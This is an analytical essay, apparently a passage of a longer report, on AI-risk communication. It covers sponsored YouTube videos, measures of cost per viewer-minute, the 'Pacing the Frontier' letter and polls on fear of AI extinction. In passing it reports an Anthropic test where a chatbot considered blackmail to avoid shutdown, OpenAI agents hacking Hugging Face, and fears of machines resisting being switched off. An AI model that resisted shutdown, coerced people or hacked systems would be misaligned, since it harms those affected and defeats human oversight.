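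The established channels already had subscribers, and YouTube recommends videos from channels people watch, so the wording of the warning probably explains little of the gap. ControlAI paid for access to an audience that the channels had spent years building, and the article doesn't give the amount. View counts also include people who didn't watch to the end.

AI safety groups that sponsor videos can lose some control over the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the videos these groups back don't always mention the worst outcomes. Some cover how to measure AI progress, or strange behaviour by existing systems. Hank Green, who presents *SciShow*, said he took the range of views seriously but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". A warning from a presenter who doubts it may persuade sceptical viewers to listen, or it may reassure them, and view counts don't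 show which.

Independent creators have a more direct incentive to exaggerate, because their income depends on clicks. Drew Spartz, whose channel *Species* has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first, so he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and it reached 10 million views.

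Only the video's title changed, so this is a better comparison than most. But Spartz has no copy of the video under the old title to compare it with, so he can't know how much of the growth came from one word. A video can also take off late for no obvious reason. The title referred to a real test, in which Anthropic checked whether models would let a fictional executive die. Anthropic's researchers had stressed how contrived the test was, but someone who sees only the title will assume that an AI tried to kill a person.

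The Future of Life Institute has also funded 30 video projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berlin trained about a dozen creators for eight weeks. One of the creators, Janet Oganah, talks mainly about AI and work to an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora. She pointed out that these viewers might never otherwise hear from the AI safety movement. Reaching 50,000 of them could matter more than another million views among people who already watch videos about technology.

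### The price of a minute

In 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out which videos give the best value. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, they propose this measure for each video:

views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The first three numbers give the minutes people spent watching. The other three are weights for how valuable the audience is, how accurately the video conveys the ideas, and how well its message fits what the assessors want the public to hear. Dividing the total by the cost gives quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Chen disclosed at the start that he works for Manifund, which funds such videos.

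For example, a commenter on the proposal estimated how many minutes of viewing each dollar bought for the short film *Writing Doom*. The film is 27 minutes long and had 507,000 views at the time. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent 507,000 × 27 ÷ 3, or about 4.6 million minutes, watching it. It had won a $20,000 prize, and if it also cost that much, each dollar bought 228 minutes. The commenter didn't know whether the prize had covered the director's time. If the true cost was $60,000, each dollar bought 76 minutes.

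The weights matter even more. The example below compares the film with an imaginary podcast for people who work in government, which gets only 60 minutes per dollar. All the weights are invented, and the weight for message is always 1.

| Weights | Film | Podcast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 60 |
| Podcast audience worth 5 times as much; fidelity 0.5 for film, 0.9 for podcast | 114 | 270 |
| Podcast audience worth twice as much; same fidelity | 114 | 108 |

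The podcast goes from far behind to far ahead and back to slightly behind, although the number of minutes watched stays the same. If each of the three weights could be twice or half its stated value, the final score could be eight times too high or eight times too low. The assessors also need a basis for the weights. Abramovitch supported a high rating for the educator Robert Miles by asking about 50 people who their favourite AI safety creator was. That measures popularity, presumably among people who already care about the subject, rather than what a newcomer learns.

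Weights don't always change the conclusion. The animation channel Rational Animations came eighth with or without them, because it had spent more than all the others combined. 80,000 Hours made a similar point about its own video on *AI 2027*. It guessed that an hour of watching the video was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading its website. Even at the lowest value, the video cost no more per adjusted hour than other projects the organisation considers worthwhile. A rough estimate can therefore be good enough to decide whether to make a video, but not to rank it against a similar one.

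lucia, a commenter on the proposal, raised a deeper objection, which is that it measures consumption and not changes in the world. Two people can watch the same ten minutes, and one may write to a legislator while the other goes to bed. The simplest improvement would be to test fidelity instead of guessing it. A creator could ask 200 viewers a week later what the video warned about, under what condition, and what it proposed.

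The simplest figure has already been used to argue for more spending. An advertisement for a three-month fellowship at Mox, an events and coworking space in San Francisco, told prospective creators that each dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes, and called this "attention arbitrage". The figure is an average for existing work, some of it by people with large audiences, so twenty beginners may do much worse.

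### Pacing the Frontier

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, for example by verifying what rival companies and countries are doing. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz emphasised in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

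That distinction helped it get signatures the 2023 pause letter couldn't. An employee who thinks a pause would be a mistake today can still want someone to develop a way to slow AI later. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signatories at launch, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The word "pace" is also softer than "pause" or "slow", and Fortune (2026) called the language "notably careful and slightly vague".

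Most reports kept the distinction between asking for a way to slow AI development and asking for a stop or a pause. The Next Web's headline said the insiders wanted "a way to slow AI down", which is simpler than the letter but close to its meaning. Notebookcheck explained that the tools would make it possible to slow development "if necessary". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* said explicitly that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

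Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) went further. It accurately described the letter as a request for an international framework "capable of throttling AI development", but presented it as part of the momentum for a slowdown. Many signatories may well want one. The letter doesn't establish that, because someone who opposes a slowdown now but wants the option later could also have signed it.

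The coverage was fairly faithful, probably because the request was a single sentence that reporters could copy. In the summary chains, too, reusing the original's key phrases helped preserve its meaning. But a reader who learned only that insiders want a way to slow AI down still wouldn't know what the tools are, or why no company will slow down alone.

The signatures are good evidence that many people inside the companies were worried, but much weaker evidence that the letter influenced Washington. The day after publication, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, but he could have said so without the letter. One guide for supporters advised them to email their representatives and not to worry about the exact request. The writer believed a staff member would glance at each message and add it to a tally of people in favour of regulating AI.

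## Surveys of what the public believes about AI catastrophe

Campaigners can count signatures and views, but they need surveys to learn what everyone else believes. A survey about AI catastrophe can measure whether people have heard a warning, agree with it, or can explain it, and how they rank the risk against other problems.

The same person can seem frightened, indifferent or confused about AI catastrophe, depending on which of her survey answers a newspaper prints. A nurse who hears on the radio that AI researchers fear human extinction might tell a pollster that she has heard the warning and thinks the risk is serious. Asked what the government should deal with first, she might name rents and hospital waiting lists. Asked how AI could kill everyone, she might describe robots with guns.

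In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That figure may be too high, since people don't like to admit missing the news. Respondents could also have followed the story without learning what the companies feared.

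Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters for the magazine The Argument, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Of those surveyed, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

### What a question about extinction measures

On 3 April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023).

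"Concerned" can refer to how likely extinction is or to how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand may be very concerned because the outcome is so terrible, while someone who puts it at 30% may have stopped worrying because they see no way to prevent it. The 46% therefore does not measure how many people expected extinction, or even how many thought it fairly probable.

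Asking about likelihood avoids this ambiguity, but people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. 70% said the same of nuclear weapons and 25% of an alien invasion, though presumably few of that 25% worry much about aliens. "Somewhat likely" is an easy answer to give about an idea someone else has just raised, and nobody knows how many of the answers about AI were of this kind.

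Small changes in wording can make agreement easier. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A person can agree with that while thinking the chance is tiny, because "could" and "potentially" leave room for doubt. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether it was a "realistic" prospect, so each person had to decide whether a small chance, such as 1%, counts as realistic.

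Many people have no firm opinion. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether AI was having a good or bad effect on society, 39% said bad, 11% said good, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer. But when Quinnipiac asked about survival, only 2% didn't choose a level of concern. The gap may reflect differences in survey method as well as in the questions. Online surveys often list "not sure" as an answer, while telephone interviewers tend to record it only if the person volunteers it.

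The order of the questions matters too, as Fox News warned in the notes to its April 2026 AI poll. Coleman and colleagues found that asking about the death of a city changed people's answers to the next question, which was about extinction. Asking about hacking or killer drones first may also change people's answers about extinction.

Most of these surveys also rely on online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questions. Pollsters adjust the results to match the population's age, sex and education, but a panel may still contain too many people who like technology, which could distort estimates of concern about AI. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If the public were split evenly between these two groups, 50% would be concerned, but a survey would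 find 55% if regular users made up 70% of its panel.

An error of five points matters, but it can't explain why one poll gives 27% and another 73%. Telephone polls also find widespread concern. In March 2026, Quinnipiac reached 1,397 adults by dialling random numbers (eMarketer, *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI*, 2026), and 80% said they were concerned about AI in general (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Question wording probably matters more than how pollsters find their respondents.

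### Agreement without priority

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that only 31% were confident AI would benefit humanity, and that around 60% of people in this and other polls were concerned about losing control of AI. But respondents considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

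Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, announced in the headline of *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), its press release for the survey, that "the public is ready to mobilize". The low ranking makes that hard to believe of the public as a whole. The release also claims, more modestly, that five groups are closest to taking civic action.

AI's low rank understates how much people worry about its effects, because someone who expects to lose their job to AI can choose "unemployment" from the list, and a parent who worries about chatbots can choose "mental health". But a person worried about human extinction would find it harder to fit that worry under another heading.

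The voter survey for The Argument asked the same people whether extinction from AI was likely and which issues mattered most to them. Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction was likely, most (25% of all voters) didn't put AI in their top two issues, so only about 2% of voters did both. Since 6% of all voters put AI in their top two, roughly two thirds of that group did not think extinction was likely. Presumably they cared about AI for other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

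The headline's "don't care" overstates the result, because the survey counts a voter who ranks AI third, after the cost of living and healthcare, the same as one who never thinks about it.

People may also give the danger a low priority because they expect it to hurt somebody else. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers surveyed 2,519 Americans in 2025, and 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% saw it as that risky for themselves. Human extinction would affect the respondents too, unless they expected it after their own deaths, so many people who call AI very risky for society probably have something smaller in mind.

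Concern about other harms from technology is much more common than concern about extinction. In early 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and 83% about its effects on privacy.

AI does rank high in one recent survey. In June 2026, the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that this placed it ahead of immigration and energy security. The share is far above the 6% of American voters, but Public First asked about the next five years and included several emerging economies. "AI development" also covers every worry about the technology, including job losses and loss of control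 over AI.

If the time frame explains much of the difference, people may see AI as a future problem rather than a current one. Jain similarly argues that the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls had shown that ending the constitutional right was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. The voter survey partly fits this view, because people opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most exposure to AI.

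### After the incidents of summer 2026

Pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face over the summer, and earlier in September a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The table includes a Politico poll reported in Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, and an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

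| Poll | Date and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults online | 17% say AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% see a significant risk, 26% a moderate risk |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days ending 20 September; 1,277 adults online | 73% worry that AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm |
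| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September; American adults | 38% are very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
| AP-NORC | Reported 8 October; American adults | About 80% call it very or extremely important that the government keeps AI under human control |

In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said in its summary line that about two thirds "warn of moderate risk", which drops the "at least" and leaves out the 17% who were almost certain. Only 48% in the same poll wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15% saw at least a moderate risk but did not choose a pause.

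The September polls show that the public is worried about AI, but they do not clearly show that worry has increased. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% did. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the August sample was about the same size as September's, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Neither question was about catastrophe, and a person can become more afraid of extinction while still finding a chatbot useful at work.

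YouGov's question about the end of the human race comes closer, and the answers have changed a lot, but only on one side of politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives these figures for Americans who were concerned:

| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

The incidents do not seem to have made everybody more afraid, since conservatives' views did not shift. Some of the political split also came before the incidents. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans from 22 to 28 June, before the news about Hugging Face, and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The overall share was the same in 2023, but Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that concern had risen from 46% to 56%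 among Democrats and fallen from 59% to 49% among Republicans.

A likely reason is that President Donald Trump, a Republican, opposes slowing AI down, and many people take their view of an unfamiliar issue from their party. By late September, 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Campaigners who looked only at the national average could miss that Republicans were becoming harder to reach.

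The incidents did not make AI the leading issue in the midterm elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported at the end of October that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. AI featured in several major races, but largely because of data centres. If AI rises in the rankings for that reason, it won't mean that voters have come to worry about extinction.

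### What people picture

None of these results shows how people think an AI catastrophe would happen. Someone worried about human survival might imagine a robot from a film, a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus, mass unemployment that leads to war, or the loss of control over AI that many experts describe.

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Most of the rest had no opinion. Since 73% were concerned about human survival and only 33% chose autonomous agents, at least 40% of Americans were concerned about survival but did not see AI acting by itself as the bigger danger. They made up more than half of those concerned about survival. CBS News also found that more people worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI acting on its own.

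Experts warn about misuse too, so people who worry more about it haven't misunderstood the risk, but their worry leads to different remedies. Someone who pictures a terrorist may want companies to check who uses their chatbots, and those checks would do nothing about a system that escapes its developers. Chan and colleagues wanted governments to be able to constrain an intelligence explosion, which a voter thinking about terrorists has no obvious reason to ask for.

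Interviews give more detail than surveys but cover fewer people. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters covering the AP-NORC poll that his main worry was jobs, including his own. He could picture driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. He then brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. He also said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

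The man in the newspaper describes an outcome and a rough mechanism, in which machines turn against people. He doesn't explain how engineers might lose control of a system they had built, or suggest any remedy. One man can't represent the public, but his answer shows how much the usual survey questions miss, since a pollster would probably have recorded only that he was "concerned".

Trippenbach and colleagues think films such as *Terminator* and *The Matrix* help people imagine losing control of AI but also make it seem like something that happens only in blockbusters. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. A viewer could also learn from *Terminator* that a machine may resist being switched off, which is close to what some experts fear, even if the film's portrayal of armed robots is inaccurate.

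A few surveys have let people answer in their own words. In 2019, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published a survey of the British public in which 42% gave a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. The survey predates ChatGPT and tested whether people knew what AI was, not whether they understood a warning about it. In 2025, Pew asked those Americans who had rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why. The most common worry was that AI would weaken people's skills and their connections with one another, not that it would cause extinction.

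Polls with fixed answers mostly don't measure how accurately the public understands the experts' warnings. Quinnipiac could have found the same 73% whether everybody or nobody understood what the experts fear. Pollsters still have good reason to prefer fixed answers, since somebody has to read and sort thousands of written ones.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. A pollster could tell 1,000 people that some scientists think AI could cause human extinction, and ask what those scientists think would happen, how sure they are and what they want done. Two readers could independently check each answer for the six parts of a warning. The pollster should ask these questions first, because an earlier question about "autonomous agents" would give people part of the answer.

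Pollsters should also ask separately whether people agree with the scientists. A sceptic may explain the argument about losing control perfectly and still think it is wrong, while a believer may be terrified of a robot army that no scientist has predicted. Existing polls count the believer as a success for the people giving the warning and the sceptic as a failure, even though only the sceptic has understood the warning correctly.

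### Crediting a change to a message

Even a real change in opinion is hard to trace to a particular message. In September 2026, the polling firm Opinium asked Britons about recent warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Almost one in four said the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. The vast majority of this group had cut down rather than stopped. An Opinium director took the result as a sign that the warnings were changing behaviour as well as attitudes.

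Respondents who said the warnings led them to use AI less may be right, but people are often wrong about why they changed a habit, and the survey question suggested a respectable reason. Someone who had grown tired of a chatbot's mistakes could easily say that the warnings had put them off. Records of how often people used AI before and after the warnings would be much better evidence.

Americans heard about the hack, the resignation and the companies' calls for a slowdown within a few months, often in the same news story. The Engagious focus groups suggest that the hack was more convincing than the executives' warnings. A pollster could test this by describing the hack to some people, a warning to others and neither to the rest. Almost everyone has now heard some of the news, though, so the test would measure only the effect of a reminder.

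Asking the same question every week would also help, because it would show whether concern jumped after the hack or after the resignation. The surveys on extinction are months apart, but they do suggest that even famous messages may have little lasting effect. In April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race. In November, six months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned in another YouGov (2023) survey. By the end of 2024, the figure was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Concern might have fallen further without the letter and the statement, but there is no sign that they started a lasting rise.
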